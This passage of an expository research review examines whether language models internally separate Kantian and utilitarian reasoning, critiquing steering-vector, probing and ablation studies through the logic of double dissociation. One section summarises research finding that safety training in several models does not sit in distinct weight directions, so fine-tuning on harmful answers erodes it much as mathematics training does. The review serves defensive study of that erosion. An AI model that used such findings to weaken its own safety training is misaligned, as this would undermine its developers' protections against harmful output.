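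| Model | Selectivity of prompting | Average specificity of vectors | Upper limit | Identical answers under both vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.021 | 0.035 | 5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.92 | 0.012 | 0.028 | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.012 | 33% |

The last column does not depend on the scoring, because no scorer could tell the two vectors apart when they lead to the same answer word for word. In one situation, a teacher suspects a student of cheating and can either follow school policy or falsify evidence. OLMo chose to follow the policy under both vectors and gave nearly the same reasons. Under the utilitarian vector, its explanation ended by appealing to due process and fairness.

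Weak steering is unlikely to explain the whole result, although the highest dose was only a sixth to a half of the average shift that the instructions produced at that layer. In Qwen, most of the identical answers in the main experiment also matched the unsteered answer, so the vectors had not changed them. Xu and Sun therefore tried vectors at the full size of the shift and at twice that size, at several layers. A few pairs reached the margin, most of them in OLMo, but none was even a fifth as selective as prompting. In the OLMo pairs that reached it at layer 20, both vectors lowered the utilitarian score, and the Kantian vector lowered it more.

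### What the two vectors have in common

Any two vectors can be split into a part they share and a part that separates them:

v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d,

where s is their average and d is half the difference between them. In all three models, the Kantian and utilitarian vectors pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities between 0.85 and 0.90. For two vectors of equal length with similarity c, the separating part d makes up (1 − c)/2 of the squared length. At a similarity of 0.90 this is 5%, and s makes up the other 95%.

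Xu and Sun attribute the shared part to how they built the vectors. "Apply Kantian deontology" differs from the neutral instruction both in requesting a theory and in specifying Kant's. Consistent with this explanation, s closely resembled the shift produced by an instruction to apply some unnamed ethical framework, and was less similar to the shift from adding a paragraph of irrelevant text. The shifts from instructions to take an economic or a legal perspective also had a large part in common, and its similarity to s was about 0.7. The "Kantian" vector may therefore mainly represent a request to answer from a particular point of view, moral or not.

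*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* reports a similar pattern in 13 models with up to 72 billion parameters. Directions for six moral systems were geometrically distinct, but researchers could largely substitute one for another when intervening on the models. The paper attributes this to a shared representation of endorsement, roughly whether the model approves of an act. Both studies found that the directions overlap in their effects, but they explain the overlap differently, since a request for a theory is not the same as approval of an act.

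One remedy is to discard s and steer with the separating direction, d, alone. At its natural size, d recovered only about a tenth of prompting's selectivity. Even that tenth may have nothing to do with moral theories, because a random vector as large as the original theory vectors recovered about as much. Any disturbance of that size tended to lower the utilitarian score more than the Kantian one. Scaling d up recovered between a quarter and four tenths of prompting's selectivity before the answers became too incoherent or inaccurate, while a random vector recovered at most an eighth. The separating direction therefore seems to carry some information that the models can use.

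Xu and Sun used patching to copy a model's activations from a run with the instruction to apply a theory into a run with a neutral instruction. They copied the activations at the last token of the prompt, at every layer. The patched model predicted the same next token as if it had received the full instruction, but the rest of its answer recovered at most a tenth of prompting's selectivity. A model with the full instruction in its prompt can attend to those words as it writes each new token, whereas the patched model could attend only to the neutral instruction. Xu and Sun conclude that the instruction acts from its own positions in the prompt, and that no single later position captures its full effect.

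To check that a steering vector could pass the test at all, Xu and Sun built vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, which were much less similar to each other (0.2 to 0.5). At twice their natural size, these vectors passed in all three models. Their average specificity was between 0.22 and 0.28, and they were 25% to 40% as selective as asking for the tone directly. Steering at one layer can therefore separate two competing targets, at least when they are as different as optimism and pessimism.

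Xu and Sun point out most of the study's limits. The models are small, the situations are few and in English, and trained or nonlinear interventions might succeed where adding a vector fails. The scoring also depends on one language model. Scores from a second model, made by another company, also showed that the vectors failed to separate the theories, but its Kantian scores correlated only weakly with the first model's, at 0.22 to 0.34. This affects the exact figures more than the main conclusion, because the identical answers and the similarity of the vectors do not depend on either scorer.

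A more important limit for claims about process is that the scores measure the reasoning a model expresses in its answer. Xu and Sun state that the scores do not measure its internal reasoning, so even a vector that passed the test could be changing only the explanation. These vectors' failure also does not show that the models lack separate Kantian and utilitarian computations, which could exist without responding to an average vector at a single layer.

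### A method that switches between theories

Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci report much more success in *Where Paths Split* (2026). They looked for places in a model where processing for the two theories is shared at first and then separates, and intervened only there. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat, Vicuna-7B and Yi-1.5-6B-Chat, which are all old models now.

Yuan and colleagues trained probes on the output of every attention head, using the deontology and utilitarianism categories of ETHICS, and identified the "shared" heads, whose output predicted the answers in both. In the feed-forward blocks, they looked for units whose incoming weights matched the model's output direction for the first token of "deontology" or "utilitarianism". A layer counted as a branch point if it had shared heads but different units for the two theories. To steer towards utilitarianism, they recalculated the activity of the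 units that matched only "deontology" as though the shared heads had been silent, and left the rest of the layer unchanged.

They tested this on 495 everyday dilemmas from Reddit. The prompt asked for a verdict and then a one-sentence reason beginning "From a", followed by the name of one of the two theories. The outcome was how much probability the model gave to the utilitarian name as opposed to the deontological one:

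| Model | No intervention | Steered to utilitarianism | Steered to deontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 62% | 84% | 20% |
| Vicuna | 81% | 61% | 15% |
| Yi-1.5 | 58% | 89% | 16% |

The intervention worked in both directions for Llama-2 and Yi-1.5. In Vicuna, steering towards utilitarianism made the model less likely to name utilitarianism than it was without steering. Yuan and colleagues describe this as a milder response, but the effect was the opposite of the one intended.

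They then developed a finer control, which lets a user ask for, say, 70% utilitarianism and 30% deontology. They ran each model under both interventions and compared its activations. At each branch point, they extracted a direction u along which the activations varied much more under utilitarian steering than under deontological steering, and a direction d for the reverse. While the model writes, the method makes the smallest change to its activations h that satisfies

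d·h − u·h = log(deontological weight / utilitarian weight).

For weights of 70% and 30%, the right-hand side is log(0.3/0.7), or about −0.85, so the activations must extend 0.85 further along u than along d. Across eleven settings from 0% to 100%, the probability Llama-2 gave the utilitarian name differed from the requested weight by about 2 percentage points on average. When Yuan and colleagues instead wrote the weights into the prompt, the average difference was about 15 points.

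Prompting was almost perfect at 0% and 100% in both Llama-2 and Vicuna, but did badly at intermediate settings. In Llama-2, asking for a weight of 60% produced 76%, and asking for 40% produced 10%. Both studies therefore found that a plain instruction makes a model adopt one theory or the other in its answer. Yuan and colleagues' method is better at producing a chosen mixture of the two.

### Comparing the two results

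The two studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Xu and Sun | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the directions | An instruction to apply one theory, compared with a neutral instruction | Activations under the two opposing interventions |
| Where they intervened | Usually one layer | Many layers at once |
| Main comparisons | The rival theory's vector, random vectors and prompting | Prompting and other steering methods |
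| Outcome | How fully a free answer applies each theory | Which theory the answer names |

Yuan and colleagues chose their directions to exclude what the two theories have in common, which avoids the main fault that Xu and Sun found in vectors built against a neutral instruction. But Xu and Sun also built a direction from the contrast between the two theories, and at its natural size that direction recovered only about a tenth of prompting's selectivity. Intervening at many layers might help, although when Xu and Sun used three layers at once, the effect was like that of steering more strongly at a single layer.

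The outcome measure probably explains more of the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues measure which of two names the model is about to write, and they chose the feed-forward units by how well the units matched the output directions for those names. The intervention may therefore change which name the model writes without changing how it evaluates the dilemma. The required format puts the verdict before the name, and Yuan and colleagues explain that the "decision points" in their theory concern which perspective the model reasons from, not whether it judges an act right or wrong.

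One of their baselines suggests that the name is easy to change. They took directions from prompts that asked for each theory and applied them at a single late layer of Llama-2. This moved the probability of the utilitarian name from 15% at one extreme to 84% at the other. A late layer is close to the output, where a small push towards one word can be enough to change the name. The probabilities of the two theories also always add up to 100%, so the measure cannot distinguish an answer that applies both theories more fully from one that applies neither.

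To check that the names had some content, Yuan and colleagues showed people 100 generated sentences from each of two models and asked whether the justification matched the named theory. It did in 81% of cases for Llama-2 and 85% for Vicuna, so the names are usually more than empty labels. But a model that has just written "From a deontology perspective" will tend to continue with something about duties, whatever made it write those words. We would expect similar results if the researchers had typed the name themselves.

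Another of their tests is better evidence because it named neither theory. The steered Llama-2 had to choose between never violating rights or duties (A) and maximising overall welfare (B). With requested utilitarian weights of 100%, 50% and 0%, it chose B in 100%, 47% and 0% of its responses. The intervention therefore affects more than the theories' names. However, the model was stating a general preference between principles, which it might not follow when it judges a case. The letters also stayed the same throughout, so the steering may simply have shifted answers from the letter A to the letter B, as happened when Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan steered along their probes' directions.

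Researchers commonly build vectors by comparing a theory's instruction with a neutral one. Xu and Sun's results suggest that a vector built this way mostly controls something other than the choice of theory. Yuan and colleagues show that internal changes can control which theory a model names and which of two principles it endorses. These findings are compatible, but neither establishes how a model reaches its verdict on a dilemma.

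The studies would be easier to compare if researchers used Yuan and colleagues' interventions while a model answered freely, then scored the answers for both theories. To learn how the model reaches its verdicts, they would also have to vary the dilemmas. If an intervention makes the model's reasoning more utilitarian, the verdicts should depend more on the number of lives at stake and less on whether someone has made a promise. If the explanations change but the verdicts depend on lives and promises as much as before, the intervention has probably changed how the model justifies its verdicts and not how it reaches them.

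## Evidence from dissociations

A researcher who ablates one part of a model and records one kind of answer may learn that the part affects that answer, but not whether it affects other answers just as much. Neuropsychologists, who study what people can and cannot do after brain damage, therefore test two tasks. In a single dissociation, damage impairs one task and spares the other. In a double dissociation, one kind of damage impairs task A and spares task B, while another kind does the reverse.

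The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the idea of double dissociation in 1955. As Davies explains in *Double Dissociation* (2010), Teuber began with the finding that damage to the temporal lobes impairs visual discrimination. If the same patients could still tell things apart by touch, the temporal lobes might serve vision in particular. But visual discrimination might also be easier to disrupt than discrimination by touch. Teuber therefore wanted a second brain area where damage impaired touch but spared vision.

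Two patients with memory problems show how such a pair can count against a theory. In the 1960s, most psychologists thought that information reached long-term memory by way of short-term memory. Patient HM fitted this theory because, after surgery on both temporal lobes, he could repeat six digits but could not remember new events. Patient KF did not fit it, because KF could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. The psychologist Tim Shallice, who later studied KF, at first told a colleague that this combination was theoretically impossible. The two cases persuaded many researchers that information can reach long-term memory by another route.

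Koenigs's patients with frontal damage answered differently from healthy people on personal dilemmas but not on impersonal ones, which is only a single dissociation. Adding the patients with hippocampal damage does not make it a double dissociation, because both groups differed from healthy people on the same task.

### Difficulty and crossed results

Suppose researchers give a language model two tasks. In the rule task, it must say whether an act breaks a stated rule. In the outcome task, it must say which of two acts saves more lives. They damage the model in three ways and get these (invented) scores:

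| | Rule task | Outcome task |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | 95% | 95% |
| Damage A | 90% | 65% |
| Damage B | 20% | 40% |
| Damage C | 60% | 92% |

Damage A seems to have hit something the model uses to compare outcomes. But the same scores could come from a small loss of one resource that both tasks use, such as the ability to keep track of details in the prompt, if the outcome task needs more of it. Shallice calls this a resource artefact. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, give the example of someone with a damaged knee who can walk but not run, because running demands more of the knee.

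After damage B, the model does better on the outcome task than on the rule task, but this may not solve the problem, because damage B could be a more severe version of damage A. Performance on the rule task might change little after a small loss of the resource and drop sharply after a large one, while performance on the outcome task declines steadily. Shallice pointed out that opposite single dissociations can arise in this way. The warning sign is that the model scores higher on both tasks after damage A than after damage B.

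By contrast, a single resource cannot explain the scores after damage A and damage C if having more of it never lowers a score. On the rule task, the score is 90% after damage A and 60% after damage C, so damage A must have left more of the resource. On the outcome task, the score is 65% after damage A and 92% after damage C, so damage C must have left more, which is a contradiction. The useful comparison is therefore between the two kinds of damage on each task, not between the two tasks after each kind of damage.

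### How one process can produce a crossed result

That argument assumes that more of the resource never hurts performance. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, objected that a single process can produce even a double dissociation. They added that psychologists who interpret dissociations assume that a variable can influence one process selectively, an assumption they thought most psychologists would reject.

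A single process can easily produce a crossed result in tests of moral judgment. Suppose the correct answer is usually "no" in the rule task and usually "yes" in the outcome task. An ablation that makes the model more likely to say "yes" lowers its score on the rule task and raises it on the outcome task, while one that makes it more likely to say "no" does the opposite. The results cross even though both ablations changed only the model's general tendency to say "yes".

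Dunn and Kirsner proposed looking for a stronger pattern, called reversed association. It requires one comparison in which the two scores change in the same direction and another in which they change in opposite directions. The invented scores show this pattern, because both fall from damage A to damage B, while one falls and the other rises from damage A to damage C. A change in readiness to say "yes" always helps one task and hurts the other, so it could explain the second comparison but not the first.

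In *Beyond Existence*, Kadlec and van Rooij work out which assumptions this inference needs. A reversed association rules out a single process if each task's score can only rise, or can only fall, as the process becomes more efficient. If both scores can only rise, an ordinary crossed result is enough to rule it out. Kadlec and van Rooij also show that the two processes behind a reversed association need not be independent, contrary to Dunn and Kirsner's claim.

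A newer version of the method, state-trace analysis, plots scores on one task against scores on the other and tests whether the points could lie on a single curve that only rises or only falls. *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind* (2023) notes that several well-known dissociations disappeared when researchers analysed them this way.

### Networks without separate modules

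Even if two tasks depend on more than one process, the system may not have a separate module for each. *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) describes damaging a small neural network that pronounced words by way of their meanings. The study was based on two patients with opposite reading problems. One read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete words, while the other read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete words.

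The network used the same two sets of connections for abstract and concrete words, but to different degrees. One set produced a rough version of a word's meaning from its letters, and the other, the clean-up connections, refined it. Removing 20% of the connections from the letters severely impaired performance on abstract words and mostly spared concrete ones. Removing 70% of the clean-up connections did more harm to concrete words. Concrete words have more features of meaning in this network, so they benefit more from the refinement.

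Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), thinks this result is mainly a matter of terminology, since anyone willing to call the two sets of connections modules has a modular explanation. Bullinaria also warns against drawing conclusions from small networks. In a network with few units, one unit can matter so much to a particular item that it acts as a module. In Bullinaria's own simulations, apparent double dissociations turned into single ones as the networks grew. Plaut's network learned only 40 words and had ten units in each hidden and clean-up layer.

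Malharin and colleagues tried an even simpler network, with 80 words and no hidden units. They made 100 damaged copies at each level of severity. When they removed random connections between letters and meanings, most copies did worse on abstract words than on concrete ones, but some showed the opposite pattern. Both deficits therefore came from damage to the same set of connections. But this network was also small, and many of the differences were modest, so the experiment doesn't resolve Bullinaria's worry about size.

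Searching through many lesions can also turn up a double dissociation by chance. Davies describes a 2006 experiment in which Kim Plunkett and a colleague trained a network to form plurals and past tenses, then made 13,720 damaged copies, each missing a random 1% of its connections. By their strictest criterion, 126 copies lost irregular verbs and kept regular ones, and one copy did the reverse. Two copies picked at random have about a 1.3 in a million chance of forming a double dissociation, but someone who examines all 13,720 will find one. A language model can be ablated in far more ways, so researchers who try thousands of ablations and report the most striking pair could easily find a double dissociation in the same way.

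Separate storage could also produce a crossed result without a difference in processing. Shallice gives the example of two patients who are blind in different parts of the visual field. Each sees what the other misses, although the same kind of processing handles both parts. A language model might similarly use different units for promises and deaths. If the rule task is about promises and the outcome task is about deaths, two ablations could give a crossed result because they remove different subject matter.

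### The Donkey Kong transistor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording tested lesion methods on a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the processor of an early Atari games console and ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on it. Then they disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

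Disabling 1,565 of the transistors made no difference, and disabling 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needed and another that only Space Invaders needed would form a perfect double dissociation, with no measurement error and no doubt about the location of the damage. But each transistor helps carry out some simple operation, such as adding two binary digits, and the games differ in which operations they need to start, so it would be wrong to conclude from the dissociation that the processor contains a Donkey Kong transistor.

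An older study, *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, damaged a simple electrical system and similarly concluded that double dissociations typically fail to reveal how a modular system divides into modules.

A double dissociation between Kantian and utilitarian answers may not show that a model has a separate mechanism for each theory. Suppose one ablation makes the model worse at giving Kantian answers and another makes it worse at giving utilitarian ones. The first might have damaged its ability to recognise what someone intends, and the second its ability to compare numbers. The two kinds of answer depend on these abilities to different degrees, but neither ability is a moral theory, and the model would use both for many other purposes.

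Jonas and Kording suggest that lesioning the processor would have been more informative if they could have made it repeat a single mathematical operation instead of running a whole game. For language models, this is a reason to test whether a model uses a particular fact, such as the number of lives at stake, instead of testing its agreement with a whole theory.

### Inference to the best explanation

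Davies replies that these counterexamples refute the rule that a double dissociation logically implies separate modules, but that neuropsychologists do not need this rule. No scientific theory follows logically from its evidence, and a double dissociation can still favour one explanation over another.

Davies puts the point in terms of Bayes' rule. If a double dissociation is ten times as probable with two routes as with one, but other evidence had favoured one route by twenty to one, one route remains twice as probable as two, even though the dissociation is good evidence for two. Networks like Plaut's add explanations that researchers would otherwise not have considered.

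This defence seems right, and it also applies to single dissociations, whose strength as evidence depends on which rival theories they exclude. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater doubts that double dissociations reliably reveal modules, but notes that even a single dissociation can be powerful evidence if whole classes of theory cannot reproduce it.

Researchers who study language models can test rival explanations of a crossed result. They can ablate thousands of random parts of the same size and count how often two of them produce a crossed result as large as the one they found. They can also apply both ablations to identical copies of one model, whereas neuropsychologists have to assume that two patients' minds had the same structure before the damage. Neuropsychologists also assume that damage only removes parts and leaves the rest working as before. This assumption can fail in language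 models, because the remaining parts sometimes compensate for the ablated ones.

### A claimed double dissociation in three models

Eugenie Shi claims a double dissociation in moral reasoning in *Rule vs. Consequence* (October 2026). The study crosses two properties of moral questions, style and polarity. Style is whether the question mentions a rule ("Given the social rule that…") or asks the model to consider outcomes and effects. Polarity is whether the correct answer is that the act is acceptable or unacceptable. Shi used templates to write the questions from scenarios in ETHICS and two similar datasets. The 720 training examples include 180 of each combination.

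Shi trained one probe to predict style and another to predict polarity, using activations at the last token of the prompt, and treated the weights of each as a direction. These are the correlations between each example's position along a direction and its labels:

| Model | Style direction and style | Style direction and polarity | Polarity direction and polarity | Positions along the two directions |
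|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.899 | 0.025 | 0.856 | 0.030 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.875 | 0.002 | 0.888 | −0.032 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.978 | 0.007 | 0.909 | −0.021 |

In Qwen, the correlation between the polarity direction and style was also close to zero (0.022). Each direction correlates with one property and barely with the other, a pattern Shi calls a double dissociation.

However, the design of the dataset would produce most of it in any case. Half of the rule questions and half of the outcome questions have the answer "acceptable", so knowing the polarity doesn't help to predict the style. Training therefore gives the style probe no reason to use polarity. The balance also limits how large the unwanted correlation could be. When two labels are uncorrelated, the squares of a direction's correlations with them cannot add up to more than 1. With a correlation of 0.899 for style, the correlation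 with polarity could not exceed

√(1 − 0.899²) ≈ 0.44,

and in Mistral it could not exceed 0.21.

The high correlations are also unsurprising. Shi calculated the correlations for Qwen on the probes' training examples. Qwen's activations have 3,584 dimensions, and with more dimensions than examples, a linear probe can almost always separate the examples into any two groups, even if the labels are random. Both probes also classified 240 held-out questions perfectly, so the activations carry the two properties. But a probe that only counted words also identified the style of those questions perfectly.

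We would expect the same table for any two properties that a model can detect and a researcher has balanced. If half the prompts were in French and half were about dogs, with equal numbers of each combination, one direction would track the language and another would track whether the prompt was about dogs. The result counts against Shi's main target, the idea that a model represents rules and prohibitions along a single axis of strictness. But it does not separate rule-based from outcome-based processing, because rule questions and outcome questions lie at opposite ends of the same direction.

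The polarity probe was perfect, even though the model itself answered only about 61% of the questions correctly. Either the model's activations contained the right answer even when its output was wrong, or the probe relied on something in the wording that correlates with the right answer.

### Tests on new wording

Shi wrote 32 questions with new phrasing, called the cleanroom set, to test whether the style probe had learned more than the templates. The probe classified 19 of them correctly (59.4%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 19% of the time. The word-counting probes scored 50.0% and 43.8%, while a simple detector for hand-picked keywords scored 75.0%.

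Shi also left out each source of scenarios in turn and tested the probe on it. Accuracy was between 90% and 100% for three sources but 51.7% for the deontology items from ETHICS, where the rule and outcome versions begin with the same words. The probe therefore failed where the templates differed least, as we would expect if it mostly recognised wording. Style was also not balanced within each source, as Shi acknowledges, so the probe could partly predict the style by recognising the source.

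Perhaps the most relevant test used neutral prompts, which mention neither rules nor outcomes. If the style direction reflected how the model reasons, an example's position along it should predict whether the model then reasons from rules or from consequences. The correlation was −0.056 (p = 0.79). Those figures imply a sample of only about 25 prompts, so the true correlation could be from about −0.44 to 0.35. The test is too small to rule out a relationship, but it provides no support for one.

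Shi acknowledges much of this, and claims only that models are sensitive to the style of a moral question. Shi writes in a footnote that a model with separable activations has distinguished two ways of being asked, "not adopted a moral theory." The evidence supports that conclusion much better than it supports the paper's title, which refers to dissociable representations of moral reasoning.

### Steering and ablating the two directions

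Interventions could still have shown a double dissociation of effects. Shi steered Qwen along each direction and measured the change, in logits, in its score for "acceptable" over "unacceptable". Adding the style direction raised the score by 2.0 on rule questions where the act was acceptable and by 2.9 on those where it was not. At a lower strength, the style direction changed the score by 1.7 on average, compared with 0.8 and 0.6 for two random directions.

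These results show an effect on the verdict, which is the only outcome Shi measured. A double dissociation would also require measuring how the model reasons, and showing that the style direction changes only the reasoning and the polarity direction changes only the verdict. On rule questions where the act was acceptable, the style direction moved the verdict further than the polarity direction did (2.0 against 1.1). A related objection, based on Xu and Sun's competing-target test, is that Shi did not compare the direction with one built for a rival framing.

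The paper also gives two values for what appears to be the same intervention. In the main results, adding the style direction at layer 10 raises the score on rule questions with acceptable acts by 2.025. In a comparison of ten layers, it lowers that score by 1.084. Without an explanation of the difference, even the sign of the effect is uncertain.

Shi's best behavioural evidence comes from ten pairs of questions on which the rule and outcome versions have opposite correct answers. Steering corrected three answers to the rule questions and changed no answers to the outcome questions. Shi argues that a general push towards "acceptable" would have changed both. But the model was already more accurate on the outcome questions, and a push of the same size need not reverse an answer that the model strongly favours. Also, only three answers changed, and if those changes had fallen at random among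 the 20 questions, all three would have landed on rule questions about one time in ten.

Another test measured how much the order in which Shi applied the two directions mattered. If the directions work independently, it should matter little. The result was at the 8th percentile of 100 random pairs, so about eight of those pairs depended on order even less. That corresponds to a p-value of roughly 0.08 rather than the reported value of less than 0.0001.

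The experiment closest to a lesion study was an ablation, which did not show a double dissociation. Removing either direction at layer 10 had almost no selective effect on the model's judgments. Shi suggests that the model encodes the information in several places, which is possible, especially since the directions can be recovered at nearly every layer of the other two models. The model may also not need the style direction to reach its verdicts. We cannot determine from the ablation which explanation is right, and Shi does not claim that the directions are necessary.

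### Distinct directions with interchangeable effects

Shi treats the near-zero correlation between the two directions as a sign that they belong to separate structures. But perpendicular directions can still have the same effect. Suppose a later layer depends only on the sum of two activations, x + y. Increasing x and increasing y are changes in perpendicular directions, with a cosine similarity of 0, but increasing either by 1 raises the sum by 1 and so has the same effect on the later layer.

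*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* found that its directions for six moral systems could largely be substituted for one another, although this worked better for some targets than for others. All six directions lay in a shared subspace of a few dimensions linked to endorsement.

This is compatible with a separate study of six models, in which Xu and colleagues inferred distinct but overlapping representations from their probes. A probe can distinguish two directions even when they have the same effect on the rest of the model.

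Interchangeable directions are close to the opposite of a double dissociation. If the deontological direction can replace the utilitarian one, removing either should affect both kinds of judgment, or have little effect because the other compensates. The results don't rule out separate processes elsewhere in the models, perhaps before a consideration becomes an endorsement, but they show why a study that measures only approval may find no difference between the theories.

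The shared subspace was already present in models that had only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, reshaped the subspace, but later training on people's preferences did not. A model therefore does not need to be trained to behave well in order to represent endorsement.

### The search for a separate safety component

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) looked for a similar separation between a model's safety training and its general abilities. Some proposed defences assume that safety depends on a few identifiable directions in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If so, developers could protect those directions during further training.

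Ponkshe and colleagues identified the directions in which safety training had most changed the weights of five Llama and Qwen models. They then trained the models further on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new weight changes that lay along those directions. This increased both mathematical ability and harmfulness more than keeping the part along an equal number of random directions. The result suggests that the directions were not specific to safety, since safety-specific directions should have mattered more for harmful behaviour than for mathematics.

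They also trained models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then removed the part of the change that lay along the safety directions. This reduced both harmfulness and accuracy on mathematics. Accuracy fell more sharply than when they removed random directions, while harmfulness fell at about the same rate. Activations for harmful and harmless prompts also overlapped.

The experiment concerns safety, not moral theories, and mostly changes weights instead of activations. But its design comes closer than Shi's to what a claim of dissociation requires, because it measures two outcomes under the same intervention and compares the results with those of random interventions of the same size. Without the mathematics test, the fall in harmfulness would have looked like evidence for a safety component.

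Joint impairment does not prove a shared process. Davies notes that two separate components may sit so close together in the brain that most injuries damage both. Two distinct computations in a model could likewise share directions. A nonlinear method might separate them, but Ponkshe and colleagues tested only linear subspaces.

### An experiment that would count

A convincing test would use two ablations and two matched measures. Researchers could match the measures by taking both from the same set of several hundred dilemmas, each written in four versions. The versions would cover every combination of whether the agent has promised not to do the act and whether the act saves one life or 50. The prompts would not name any moral theory or use words such as "rule" or "consequences".

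The researchers would then measure how far adding the promise lowers the model's score for doing the act, and how far raising the number of lives increases it. They could look for parts to ablate by patching activations between the versions. Ablation P targets a part that seems to carry the influence of the promise, and ablation L a part that seems to carry the influence of the lives. A crossed result might look like this, again with invented numbers:

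| | Effect of the promise | Effect of the lives |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Ablation P | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| Ablation L | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Average random ablation | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Both effects are differences between versions of the same dilemma, so an ablation that raised the model's tendency to say "yes" by a fixed amount would leave them unchanged. The effects are equally large before ablation, so a difference in difficulty is a less likely explanation. Researchers could test this further by applying each ablation at several strengths and plotting one effect against the other, as in state-trace analysis. If both ablations only reduced a single resource, all the points should fall on one curve. General damage to the model would weaken both effects and also lower scores on unrelated tests of knowledge and reading.

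Researchers would also have to ask the damaged model whether anyone had made a promise and how many people were in danger. If ablation P made the model unable to report the promise, it would have damaged the model's reading of the dilemma. It would be more interesting if the model correctly reported the promise but no longer took it into account.

To guard against chance findings, researchers should choose the ablations on one set of dilemmas and measure their effects on another. They should compare the result with those from thousands of random pairs of ablations, and also ablate both parts together in case each can compensate for the other. The pattern should then recur with new wording, with duties other than keeping promises, and in models from other developers. If ablation P weakened the effect of promises but not of a duty to tell the truth, the ablated part would be specific to promises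 rather than involved in duties in general.

Even a clean result would not rule out one alternative, that the model weighs a broken promise against the lives at stake. Separate parts of the model might supply the weight of the promise and the value of the lives, so the two ablations would still give a crossed result. The four versions of each dilemma can help test this alternative before any ablation. If the model adds up the considerations for and against the act, going from one life to 50 should change its score by about the same amount with or without the promise. If the promise works as a rule that excludes the act, the number of lives should matter much less once the agent has promised.
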